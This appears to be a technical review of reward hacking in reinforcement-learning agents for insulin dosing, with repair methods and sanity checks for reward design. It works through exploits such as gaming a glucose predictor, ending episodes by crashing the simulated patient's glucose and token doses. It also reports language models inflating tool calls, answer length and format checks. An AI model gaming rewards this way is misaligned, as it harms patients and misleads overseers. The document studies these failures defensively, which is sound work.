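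The 80.06 figure is probably not a mean. The results section gives the same number for a single simulated moment, at noon, an hour after a meal and a dose. The paper also reports that glucose was in range 64.06 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 80. Taku and colleagues cut off sensor readings below 40 mg/dL, so even if every low reading was 40 and every in-range reading was 70, a mean of 80.06 would require glucose to be below 70 at least 21 percent of the time. The paper presents the policy as safe and does not report low glucose anywhere near that often.

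If 80.06 is a single reading, the reward of 10 means only that the reading was in range. Taku and colleagues varied the target range and added stronger penalties for lows, but they didn't compare the flat bonus with one that peaks in the middle of the range. They also trained for only ten episodes, which they acknowledge was too few for full convergence. The study therefore doesn't show how a flat reward affects a trained agent. The comparison of nine reward functions on one simulated patient is better evidence, because the flat reward produced more lows than any other.

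### Steering towards errors in the glucose predictor (derived)

GUIDE calculates its glucose term from predicted readings, so an agent can earn points by finding doses for which the prediction is too favourable. Suppose glucose would stay at 170 without treatment, which scores 218 points an hour. The predictor estimates that a 10-unit bolus will bring glucose to 90 for the next hour, which scores 436. In the real patient, the same bolus would bring glucose to 60, which scores −840. The agent is therefore trained on a score 218 points higher than for no treatment, although the dose would really score 1,058 points lower.

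The agent can exploit the error without detecting it, because it compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimated return, and overestimated options are more likely to come out highest. Suppose the twelve time slots for a bolus are equally good, but the estimated score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 100 points. The slot with the highest estimate will then be overrated by about 163 points on average. Real errors for neighbouring slots would be similar, which lowers this figure, but GUIDE's agent also chooses among doses and snack sizes, which raises it.

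The patient records could make the predictor likely to underestimate how dangerous a large bolus is. All 25 adults used automated insulin delivery, which can reduce background insulin when glucose is falling. If a pump did this after a large bolus, the record shows a milder drop than the bolus alone would have caused. The predictor receives past background insulin as an input, but the error may remain unless the simulation reproduces the pump's later adjustments correctly.

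CQL-BC discourages actions that are rare in its training data, but that offers little protection against this route. Those data came from the simulator, so the agent stays close to experience that already contains the predictor's errors.

A designer can make these errors harder to exploit by training several predictors on different parts of the record and using the lowest of their scores for each action. The predictors tend to disagree where data are scarce, so a dose that only one of them rates highly gets a low score. This doesn't help with an error that all of them share, such as the one caused by pump adjustments.

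### Ending the episode early (derived, then patched)

Fox and colleagues used the negated Magni risk as their reward. They modified it because an agent could accumulate less negative reward by driving glucose below 10 mg/dL, which ended the episode. They report no agent that did this.

Whether ending the episode early would have increased the agent's total reward depends on how well it could do otherwise. An agent that can't yet do better than holding glucose at a steady 200 mg/dL loses about 6.8 points every five minutes. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about 680 points if the episode continues indefinitely. If the agent instead injects enough insulin to lower glucose by 10 mg/dL every five minutes, the episode ends after a little over an hour and a half. Calculated from true glucose values, the total loss on the way down is about 840 points, so the agent does better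 by keeping the patient at 200.

But Fox and colleagues define the glucose value in their reward as a sensor reading, which can't go below 40. Clipping the input this way stops the risk from rising above about 84 points per step and reduces the total loss to about 430. If the code follows that definition, killing the simulated patient scores better than leaving glucose at 200. An agent that can keep glucose close to 140 has no incentive to do this, because it loses almost nothing by continuing. The danger is greatest early in training, when the agent controls glucose badly.

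Either fix removes the incentive to end an episode early. The penalty of 100,000 points easily outweighs anything the agent could gain by doing so. The other fix adds 100 points to every reward, which is more than the highest risk (about 84) in the sensor's range of 40 to 400 mg/dL.

Designers still take this precaution. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) also derives its reward from the Magni risk and subtracts 10,000 points if glucose leaves the range of 10 to 600 mg/dL before the 48-hour episode ends.

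### Extra tool calls and longer answers (documented)

The clearest recent evidence comes from training language models, because some researchers have removed a single term and measured what happened.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions using software tools. One version of the reward gave credit for making the calls in a reference solution but subtracted nothing for extra calls. The reference solutions averaged 3.15 calls per question, while the trained model averaged 18.33, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. It found 98 percent of the required tools, but in 97 percent of episodes it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer.

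Adding precision, the share of the model's calls that were needed, to the reward solved the problem. With each of three rewards that included precision, the model always finished and its average number of calls was within 0.1 of the reference. The experiment skipped the usual warm-up on worked examples so that only the reward would constrain the model. A model with that warm-up might have gamed the term less.

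The same gap could appear in a diabetes reward. If one rule gives a bonus for each snack eaten at low glucose and no rule penalizes unnecessary snacks, recommending more food can raise the rule score but never lower it. The glucose term alone would have to discourage excess snacks.

A model can also game a score by writing longer answers. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a term that kept answers close to the length of a reference. Without the length term, the larger of the two models tested both ways scored 67.0 and wrote answers 53 percent longer than the references. With the term, it scored 48.6. *How2Everything* interprets the higher score as the model gaming the score for the instructions themselves through verbosity, with the length term as the remedy. The longer answers may also have been more complete in some cases.

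Format rules have a similar weakness. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents whose rewards depend on correctly formatted tool calls and a correct final answer. The agents can meet both conditions without using what the tools return, for instance by repeating one call template that reliably passes the format check. The paper proposes requiring agents to identify the retrieved evidence behind their reasoning, so that the reward can depend on that evidence as well as the call.

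### Patches that create new terms to game

Each fix adds or changes a formula that the agent then trains on. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that every additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

Kwon and colleagues penalize inaction to offset the other penalties, which can discourage an agent from acting at all. At a glucose of 250, the inaction penalty subtracts 0.35 points every five minutes. But after a correction dose, doing nothing is often the right treatment, because the insulin needs time to work.

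The agent can avoid the penalty for not recommending a bolus by recommending one of any size. If it recommends 0.1 units twenty minutes after a correction, it loses 0.0055 points to friction and 0.01 to the spacing rule. If 6 units of insulin are still active, it loses another 0.075, for a total of about 0.09. In that case, the agent saves 0.26 points by recommending a dose that does almost nothing for the patient.

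The simulator rejects a second bolus within an hour. If a rejected request still counts as an action, the agent can avoid the penalty at every step by requesting boluses that the patient never receives. Otherwise, it can avoid the penalty only when the simulator accepts a bolus, which gives the patient an extra injection.

A designer might respond with a minimum dose, like GUIDE's 2 units. This would make the token bolus less attractive, but an agent that still used it would now be giving 2 units of unneeded insulin. A better repair would be to apply the inaction penalty only when glucose is high, little insulin is active and the forecast shows glucose staying high. The agent would then not be penalized for waiting after an adequate dose. However, forecast errors would now affect this rule as well as the main term.

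*LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a language-model search agent a bonus for using tools, but only if its answer earns some credit, and the bonus stops growing after 30 calls. The credit condition prevents the agent from earning the bonus with wrong answers, but an agent that has found the right answer after five calls can still increase its bonus by making 25 more.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives no bonus for tool calls and subtracts points only for calls that a second language model labels unnecessary. An agent can't increase its reward by making extra calls under this rule, but it might learn to write unnecessary calls that the second model wrongly labels necessary. In GUIDE, a rule that penalizes only unnecessary injections would raise the same problem, because the designer would need a reliable way to decide which injections the patient needed.

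## Experiments with misspecified glucose rewards, and attempts to repair them

Few researchers report a diabetes agent gaming its reward by accident, but several have caused this on purpose. They train an agent on a reward with a known error, then score its behaviour with a second reward that was not used in training.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit errors in a reward more. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting COVID-19 restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each task, the largest neural network had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, though all of them were tiny by today's standards.

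### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort the errors in their proxies into three kinds, and a rule term can contain any of them.

A *misweighted* proxy scores the right things but gives them the wrong relative weights. If a patient would accept a repeated injection whenever it improves the glucose score by at least 200 points, a repetition penalty of 1,000 points is five times too large.

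A proxy has the wrong *ontology* when it measures something other than what the designer cares about. A rule against a second bolus within three hours has this fault because it measures the time since the last bolus instead of the insulin still active.

A proxy has the wrong *scope* when it measures the right thing in only some of the places or times where it matters. For example, a sleep rule might penalise recommendations between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., but the agent could wake a night-shift worker who is still asleep at noon without being penalised.

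The table lists the nine proxies and what happened to the true reward as the networks grew.

| Task | Error in the proxy | Kind | True reward with larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No fall |
| Highway | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Abrupt fall |
| Highway | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontology | Abrupt fall |
| Highway | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt fall |
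| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Weight | No fall |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival with little shooting instead of game score | Ontology | No fall |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Ontology | Gradual fall |

The boundaries between the kinds aren't sharp. Ignoring political cost, for instance, is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

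The abrupt falls came from a change in strategy. When the reward used average speed instead of commute time, small networks let cars merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the main road slightly. Larger networks kept those cars from merging, so traffic on the main road flowed freely and average speed rose, but the people on the ramp could not complete their commutes. This change was hard to predict from the small networks' results, so Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors for suspicious policies.

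Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew, including three of the four misweighted ones, so a wrong weight is not always a serious fault. But Pan and colleagues also varied training length in Riverraid, using the proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. Testing only network size would not have revealed this problem.

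All four misweighted proxies gave a penalty too little weight, so the study provides no evidence about what happens when a penalty is weighted too heavily, which is the greater worry with GUIDE's repetition term.

### Health risk and cost change places

For the glucose task, Pan and colleagues used the simulator from Fox and colleagues. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels. They made the expected cost of treatment the true reward, reasoning that a patient with little money might choose the cheapest plan over the safest one. They priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32.

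Larger networks reduced the health risk further but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. At these prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. If a larger network gave 5 extra units a day (an invented figure), treatment would cost $1.60 a day more. The extra insulin would save money only if it prevented at least one visit every 844 days.

The result counts as a failure only because the experiment defined cost as the true reward. Many patients would pay $1.60 a day for lower risk and would not say this agent had gamed its reward.

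*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same task with the roles reversed. The true reward was based on health risk, and the proxy prioritized saving money. The failure was far worse than with the original roles. The agent trained on the proxy had a median true reward of −599,000, compared with −43,400 for an agent trained on the true reward. Later studies of this task use the same reversed setup.

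*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* runs this task for 5,760 steps, or 20 days. If Laidlaw and colleagues used runs of the same length and measured risk with the Magni function, the proxy-trained agent's total works out to an average risk of 104 per step, which is the risk of a steady glucose of about 590 mg/dL.

This may be because the cost, as Pan and colleagues describe it, includes insulin and emergency visits for low glucose but nothing for high glucose. A policy that never gives insulin therefore costs nothing, although it would kill a person with type 1 diabetes. That policy would also have been the best possible one in the original experiment, where cost was the true reward.

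In these studies, "true reward" means only the score that the researchers withheld from the agent. Neither health risk nor cost covers everything a patient wants. Whether GUIDE's rules are misspecified also depends on what counts as the true reward. If it is the glucose term alone, every rule that changes a decision is a misspecification, but if it includes how much patients dislike repeated injections, leaving out the repetition rule is the misspecification. Experiments can measure how far a policy trained on one reward falls short on another, but someone still has to decide which reward patients would endorse.

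### Two formal definitions

The definition of reward hacking used so far is vague because it depends on behaviour doing "badly" on the true reward. Researchers have tried to make it exact.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy A has a higher return than some policy B on the proxy but a lower return on the true reward. The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans three rooms. The same calculation applies to rule penalties.

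Suppose a patient equally dislikes being woken, eating an unwanted snack and repeating an injection. Each can happen at most once a day and subtracts 1 point from the true reward. The designer's proxy reward subtracts a point only for waking. Policy A never wakes the patient but causes the snack and the repeated injection, so it scores 0 on the proxy and −2 on the true reward. Policy B wakes the patient but causes neither of the others, so it scores −1 on both. A scores higher than B on the proxy but lower on the true reward, which makes this pair of reward functions hackable.

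Adding a rule for snacks fixes this if every policy does the same thing each day. Two policies with different proxy scores then differ by at least 1 point, and the one missing rule can cancel that difference but not reverse it. The fix fails if policies can act at random. A policy that wakes the patient on half of all days and always repeats an injection scores −0.5 on the proxy and −1.5 on the true reward, which is higher than policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

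Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Dividing GUIDE's reward by 1,000 preserves the ranking, as does potential-based shaping, but setting a repetition penalty to 990 points when it should be 1,000 changes it. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pair of rewards always exists.

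A proxy that meets the definition can be hacked, but training will not necessarily lead to hacking, and any harm may be small. Pan and colleagues' three harmless misweighted proxies almost certainly meet the definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding standard, which depends on a *reference policy*, such as the treatment a patient already has. The designer calculates the proxy and true rewards for each state and action that occur under this policy. If the two rewards are positively correlated (r > 0), the proxy is reasonable. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy.

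In the glucose task, lower cost went with better health under the reference policy, probably because a competent controller sometimes causes lows, which raise both the expected hospital bill and the health risk. An agent that withholds insulin causes no lows but leaves the patient with high glucose, where the bill falls as the risk rises, so the correlation no longer holds.

In the earlier experiments, a positive correlation between proxy and true returns was not enough to keep agents from losing true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two returns over whole runs and found them positively correlated in most cases, even after training.

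Under the second definition, whether a policy is hacking depends on the reference policy it is compared with. Suppose time in range were the true reward. GUIDE's SAC agent kept glucose in range 69.4 percent of the time and the random policy 62 percent, so the agent would not be hacking relative to the random policy. It would be hacking relative to the patient's existing pump if that pump kept glucose in range 75 percent of the time.

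### Staying close to a reference policy

The second definition also suggests a repair. If the proxy is reliable only in the states the reference policy visits, training should penalize the agent for visiting other states. This changes the training but not the flawed reward itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far the agent has strayed from the reference policy by comparing how often the two visit each combination of state and action. Their measure, the chi-squared divergence, adds up (agent's share)² / (reference's share) over all combinations and subtracts 1. Suppose the reference policy leaves glucose dangerously high 1 percent of the time. If we count only whether glucose is dangerously high or not, an agent that leaves it so 2 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.01, and one that does so 10 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.82. The agent therefore loses almost no reward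 for small departures but a great deal for large increases in something rare.

They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × divergence)]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its reward under the reference policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the divergence is 2, the true reward must improve by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

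A computer can't list every state a patient might be in, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the states the agent reaches from those the reference policy reaches. The more confidently this network classifies a state as the agent's, the more reward the agent loses.

For the glucose task, the reference policy was a network trained to imitate a standard controller, which sets the insulin dose based on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

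| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained with a penalty for different actions | −73.4 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained with a penalty for different states | −54.7 |
| Trained with a penalty for different states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

With the penalty on states and actions together, an agent trained on the misspecified reward closed 86 percent of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Training on the same reward without a penalty had disastrous results.

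Penalising only differences in actions prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the reference policy. This kind of penalty compares the agent's action in each situation with the one the reference policy would take. An agent that gives 0.01 units less insulin every five minutes barely differs from the reference policy at any step, but by the end of the day it has withheld almost 3 units. Glucose drifts up, and the penalty then compares the agent's actions with what the reference policy would do at the higher level. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement.

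The imitation term in GUIDE's TD3-BC and CQL-BC algorithms is also a penalty on actions. It may help for other reasons, but this result is a reason not to rely on it to contain a faulty rule. Small differences have fewer chances to build up in GUIDE, which makes 24 decisions a day instead of 288.

The good result depended on the weight of the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven weights for the version that scored −47.6, and only three produced a policy that beat the reference policy. The true reward was −164,000 with the smallest weight and −113,300 with the largest. They chose the best weight using the true reward, but a designer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy.

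The method also limits the agent to actions the reference policy sometimes takes. If patients in the records never ate a small snack before exercise, the agent couldn't learn to recommend one. But staying close to real patients' records also keeps the agent where a learned simulator such as GUIDE's has data, which would make errors in the simulator's glucose predictions harder to exploit.

### Correcting the reward from comparisons

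When an agent misbehaves, the designer usually edits the reward and retrains the agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this with preference-based reward repair (PBRR), which keeps the designer's formula and adds a learned correction to it.

Each round starts by training an agent on the current reward. A person then compares runs by this agent with runs by a reference policy and judges which are better. A network learns a correction that makes the reward match those judgments.

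Many corrections would fit the same answers, so PBRR favours those that stay near zero for pairs the original reward already ranked correctly. If the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, PBRR favours lowering the score of the worse run over raising that of the better one. PBRR weakens both preferences in later rounds, in case they don't suit the problem.

The second snack at a glucose of 65 gains 529 points, which doesn't outweigh GUIDE's assumed repetition penalty of 1,000, but a clinician would prefer the day with that snack. PBRR would tend to fix this case by subtracting at least 471 points for leaving glucose at 65, without changing the repetition penalty. The penalty would still block other useful repeats until somebody compared days that contained them.

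In the glucose task, the proxy again rewarded saving money more than health, and the reference policy imitated a few expert demonstrations. Averaged over three runs, PBRR did better than its reference policy and all five alternatives tested. One of the five trained on the proxy with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties but had no comparisons to learn from. PBRR matched or beat the alternatives even when its reference policy acted at random.

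The comparisons came from a program that had access to the true reward and usually picked the better run. A clinician would have to compare many pairs of 20-day glucose records and pick the better one in each.

The repaired glucose reward also failed. When the researchers trained an agent on it for longer than they had during the repair, the agent's true reward eventually fell. The repaired highway and COVID-19 rewards did not fail this way. A correction learned from one agent's mistakes may not cover those of an agent trained for longer.

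PBRR is provably at least as good as the reference policy once the agent stops changing from round to round. The proof assumes error-free answers about how far each run fell short of the best possible decisions, and a comparison of every pair of runs. The experiments did not meet these conditions.

### Training against the worst consistent reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation between proxy and true reward as Laidlaw and colleagues, but trust the proxy less. Many rewards have a correlation of, say, 0.9 with the proxy under the reference policy, and any of them could be the true one. Their max-min method trains the agent to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards gives it the lowest score.

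Searching through all these rewards would be hopeless, but the worst one has an exact formula. With gains in the same units as before, the true gain under it is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(divergence − proxy gain²)

For the earlier example, with r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2, this gives 0.20, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.19. At a divergence of 4, this gives −0.24 and the bound gives −0.25. The two methods therefore have much the same aim but weight the penalty differently.

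Liu and colleagues compared them on the glucose task. They also ran Laidlaw and colleagues' method with more training for the network that recognises the agent's visits, because it was inaccurate after the original training.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Score under the worst consistent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −79.7 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −49.7 | −27.54 |
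| The same, with a better-trained second network | −48.3 | −8.79 |
| Max-min | −48.2 | −1.71 |

On the true reward, max-min was only 100 points better than the improved version of the older method, well within the variation between runs. Nearly all of the gain over the original method came from training the second network properly. Max-min has a clear lead only in the last column, the score it was trained to maximise.

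Even there, all three trained policies score below zero. Every reward in the set gives the reference policy an average of 0, so copying the reference would have had a better worst case than any of them. An agent that maximised its worst case would do at least as well as the reference, so the training must have stopped short of the best solution. In the glucose experiment, the second network found no states that the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare ones, and in such states the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

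The designer also has to choose r. Liu and colleagues trained agents with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.9 for glucose. This method is usable in practice because it doesn't require knowing the true reward. But a higher r means fewer candidate rewards and usually a milder worst case, so a good score may partly reflect an optimistic assumption about r.

Their results on the COVID-19 task show that staying close to a reference policy can fail altogether. In these runs, Laidlaw and colleagues' method scored −12.84 on the true reward, below the reference policy's −12.01, which meets their own definition of reward hacking. Max-min scored −11.01.

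A second version of max-min is better suited to rewards with rule terms. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms and that only the weights are uncertain, so the worst case has to be a plausible re-weighting instead of an arbitrary function. It scored −9.90 on the COVID-19 task, the best of the methods compared. The designer can also use the worst-case weights to see which term's weighting the policy is most sensitive to.

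This protection weakens if the designer has left a term out. The COVID-19 proxy has no term for political cost. The second version's worst-case score was +0.65 when only the proxy's own terms could be re-weighted, but fell to −0.17 when political cost could also be included.

Liu and colleagues didn't run this version of the method on glucose control, because the proxy and true rewards in that task are each a single quantity. The simulator provides many other health measures, but the researchers judged that choosing among them takes medical knowledge. GUIDE's reward has the form the method needs, since it is a sum of six terms with uncertain weights. To apply the method, the designer would have to supply a reference policy that is safe for the patient and a term for every harm that matters, including any the current rules omit, such as an excessive single dose.

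## Checks before training: does the reward rank outcomes as people do?

Unlike the researchers in those glucose experiments, the designer of a real system has no true reward to score agents with. But the designer can describe two days to a clinician, ask which is better, and check whether the reward function gives that day the higher total. This check needs only the reward function and a few trajectories (records of the states and actions in an episode), so the designer can do it before training.

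### Eight sanity checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight checks for faults in a reward function. The checks were written for self-driving cars but can be applied to other tasks. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who both worked on that paper, later co-wrote the GUIDE paper, which does not report applying the checks to its own reward. Failing any of the first four checks in the table reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

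| Check | Question | GUIDE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of acting, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same? | Yes, if the rules are meant as learning aids |
| Preference order | Does the better of two outcomes get the higher total? | Not always (worked below) |
| Indifference point | How much risk does the reward make worthwhile? | Possibly far too much (worked below) |
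| Learnable loophole | Does a bad habit raise the return? | None reported, several derived |
| Missing attribute | Does an outcome that people care about have no term? | No stated rule on the size of a dose |
| Redundant attribute | Do two terms count the same outcome? | Glucose, insulin and repetition terms may all penalise a second dose that causes a low |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers tune the reward until one algorithm did well? | Not stated |
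| Incomplete description | Is part of the problem missing from the paper? | Yes, the rules' functions and bounds |

To check for loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a trajectory that contains a bad habit, then scoring it again with only that habit edited out. If the original scores higher, the reward function favors the habit. They look for such habits in trained agents, but a designer can run the same comparison on imagined days, for example by scoring a day with a single 10-unit dose against the same day with two 5-unit doses.

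Redundancy is harder to repair. A driving reward might penalise both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Neither term can be deleted without loss, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair term also covers wear. Knox and colleagues suggest separating out the overlap and counting it once. In a glucose reward, the repetition rule would then cover only the nuisance of another injection.

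A review that applied the checks to 19 published papers on driving found that 13 clearly rewarded a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Of the ten papers examined in detail, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so the reviewers had to write to the other nine papers' authors.

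Nine of those ten rewards could be used to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher total. Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, still found that the size of a collision penalty was often hard to interpret because its effect depended on all the other terms. They called for a standard framework for validating rewards.

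### Three days for a clinician to rank

In diabetes, the equivalent of the parked car is a day on which the agent makes no recommendations. The table compares two such days with one on which the agent acted eight times. It uses GUIDE's published glucose term and again assumes a penalty of 1,000 points for each repeated action. Like Knox and colleagues, we add up the rewards without discounting, but discounting them as GUIDE does would not change how the days rank.

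| Day | Glucose (mg/dL) | Actions | Time in range | Time below 70 | Glucose score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 for 20 hours, 200 for 4 | 8, including 4 repeats | 83% | 0% | 11,171 | 7,171 |
| B | 170 for 12 hours, 200 for 12 | None | 50% | 0% | −3,142 | −3,142 |
| C | 125 for 22 hours, 60 for 2 | None | 92% | 8% | 24,720 | 24,720 |

The reward ranks A above B, as a clinician would. Most errors in the rules would not change this ranking. B would score higher only if the eight actions on day A lost an average of more than 1,789 points each. GUIDE's largest insulin coefficient is 2,000, so losses that large could occur unless the unpublished bounds prevent them.

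Day A should also rank above day C, because A meets the American Diabetes Association's goals for time in range and for lows, while C spends twice the recommended maximum time below 70. But C's total reward is more than three times A's.

C would still score highest without the rule penalties, so they don't cause the wrong ranking. Each hour at 60 instead of 150 loses 1,495 points, but an agent can make up that loss by holding glucose at 125 instead of 150 for less than three hours. For A to outscore C on glucose, the slope below 70 would have to be about 64 points per mg/dL instead of 7. The Magni risk that Fox and colleagues used ranks these days correctly, with totals of about 400 for A, 1,060 for C and 1,290 for B, where lower is better.

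A misranked pair shows that the reward has a flaw, but not how much harm the flaw will do. With GUIDE's trained agents, glucose was below 70 less than 1 percent of the time, perhaps because an agent that can hold glucose at 125 can usually avoid lows too. The flaw would matter more for a patient whose glucose is hard to predict, because aiming for 125 instead of 150 would cause more lows.

### How much low glucose one avoided action is worth

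Two of the nine driving rewards correctly scored the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues tested how much risk they tolerated. They compared a certain outcome, staying parked, with a gamble that ends in either a completed trip or a crash. The indifference point is the probability p of success at which both options have the same expected return:

G(certain) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure)

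Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when p, the probability of completing a trip, is 5/6, or five completed trips for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway through a trip, that is one crash every 55 km.

Under all nine rewards, driving scored better than staying parked, even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the rewards came from a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody.

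Knox and colleagues want the collision penalty to reflect the risk people accept in practice. If the full penalty would teach an agent early in training never to move, the designer can phase it in.

Suppose a snack would immediately raise glucose to 75, but a rule penalises eating it. The table shows how many minutes the agent could leave glucose low before skipping the snack lost more points than eating it. Each penalty is the largest published coefficient for its group, treated as a number of points.

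| Penalty avoided | Glucose at 65 | Glucose at 60 | Glucose at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep rule, 100 points | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Meal rule, 200 points | 23 minutes | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Repetition rule, 1,000 points | 113 minutes | 63 minutes | 34 minutes |

To avoid one repeated action, the agent could leave glucose at 60 for 63 minutes, more than the recommended daily limit for time below 70. Or it could leave glucose at 50 for 34 minutes, more than twice the daily limit of 14 minutes below 54. The penalties can also add up. If the agent recommends a second snack at night, soon after a late dinner, it might break all three rules and lose 1,300 points, more than it would lose by leaving glucose at 60 for 82 minutes.

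The same calculation works when a low is possible but not certain. Suppose glucose is 75 and the agent recommended a snack an hour ago. Another snack would keep glucose at 75 for the next hour and score −891 points after the repetition penalty. Without it, glucose either stays at 75, which scores 109, or drops to 50, which scores −1,680. The two choices score equally on average when the chance of the drop is about 56 percent, so the snack scores better only if the drop is more likely than that.

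No clinician would wait for odds that high. If a clinician would accept at most a 5 percent chance, the penalty should be no more than 89 points. The actual penalty in GUIDE may already be that small, and anyone with the full formulas could check this with simple arithmetic.

### One number for many comparisons

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine such comparisons into a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and the designer checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order. The coefficient is

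(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result is 1 when the two orders agree completely and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

We use days A, B and C and a new day D as an example with four trajectories. Day D has no actions, and glucose is 170 for ten hours, 200 for twelve and 60 for two. D is worse than B because it adds a low, and worse than C because it has the same low and much higher glucose for the rest of the day. D's total under GUIDE's reward is −5,258. Clinicians might disagree about whether B or C is better, so we leave that pair out, which the method allows.

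| Clinician's judgment | GUIDE with the assumed penalty | Magni risk with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Agrees | Agrees |
| A is better than C | Disagrees | Agrees |
| A is better than D | Agrees | Agrees |
| B is better than D | Agrees | Agrees |
| C is better than D | Agrees | Agrees |
| TAC | (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6 | 5 / 5 = 1 |

If the clinician instead called B and C equally bad, Y would be 1 and GUIDE's coefficient would fall to 3 / √(5 × 6), or 0.55.

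Because TAC depends only on order, dividing the whole reward by 1,000 doesn't change it. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for tasks that never end. For GUIDE's 24-hour day, the potential must also be zero at the end. Using only order also means that TAC counts all disagreements equally, whether the reward puts two nearly equal days in the wrong order or ranks a dangerous day above a safer one.

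### Do designers choose better rewards with it?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid where an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and tried to pick which of two reward functions fitted it better. The ranking was based on how much time each agent spent not hungry, as a stand-in for an expert's opinion.

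Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranking, 93 percent when they also saw the TAC scores, and 95 percent when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They rated their mental workload at 3.19 on a seven-point scale without the scores, 1.96 with them, and 1.83 with both the scores and the chart. The study did not count the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

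Designers rarely get to choose between two finished rewards. So in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of a composite reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of those pairs. Whenever participants changed the weights, they saw the new return for both trajectories in each pair. Six of them also saw the TAC score.

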